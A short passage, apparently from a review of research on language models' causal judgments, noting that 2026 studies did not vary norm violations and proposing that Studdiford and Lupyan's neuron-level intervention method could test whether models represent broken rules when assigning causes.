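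None of these 2026 studies varies whether an event breaks a norm, so they leave open whether current models share people's norm-sensitive judgments. Studdiford and Lupyan's method could help answer that question because it examines how a model arrives at its answers. They found artificial neurons that responded to a problem's particular content and others that responded to its structure, then altered their activity. The neurons that responded to content were mainly responsible for the match with people. Researchers could use the same method to look for activity that represents a broken rule, then test whether altering it changes which event the model calls the cause without changing its answers about what would have happened.
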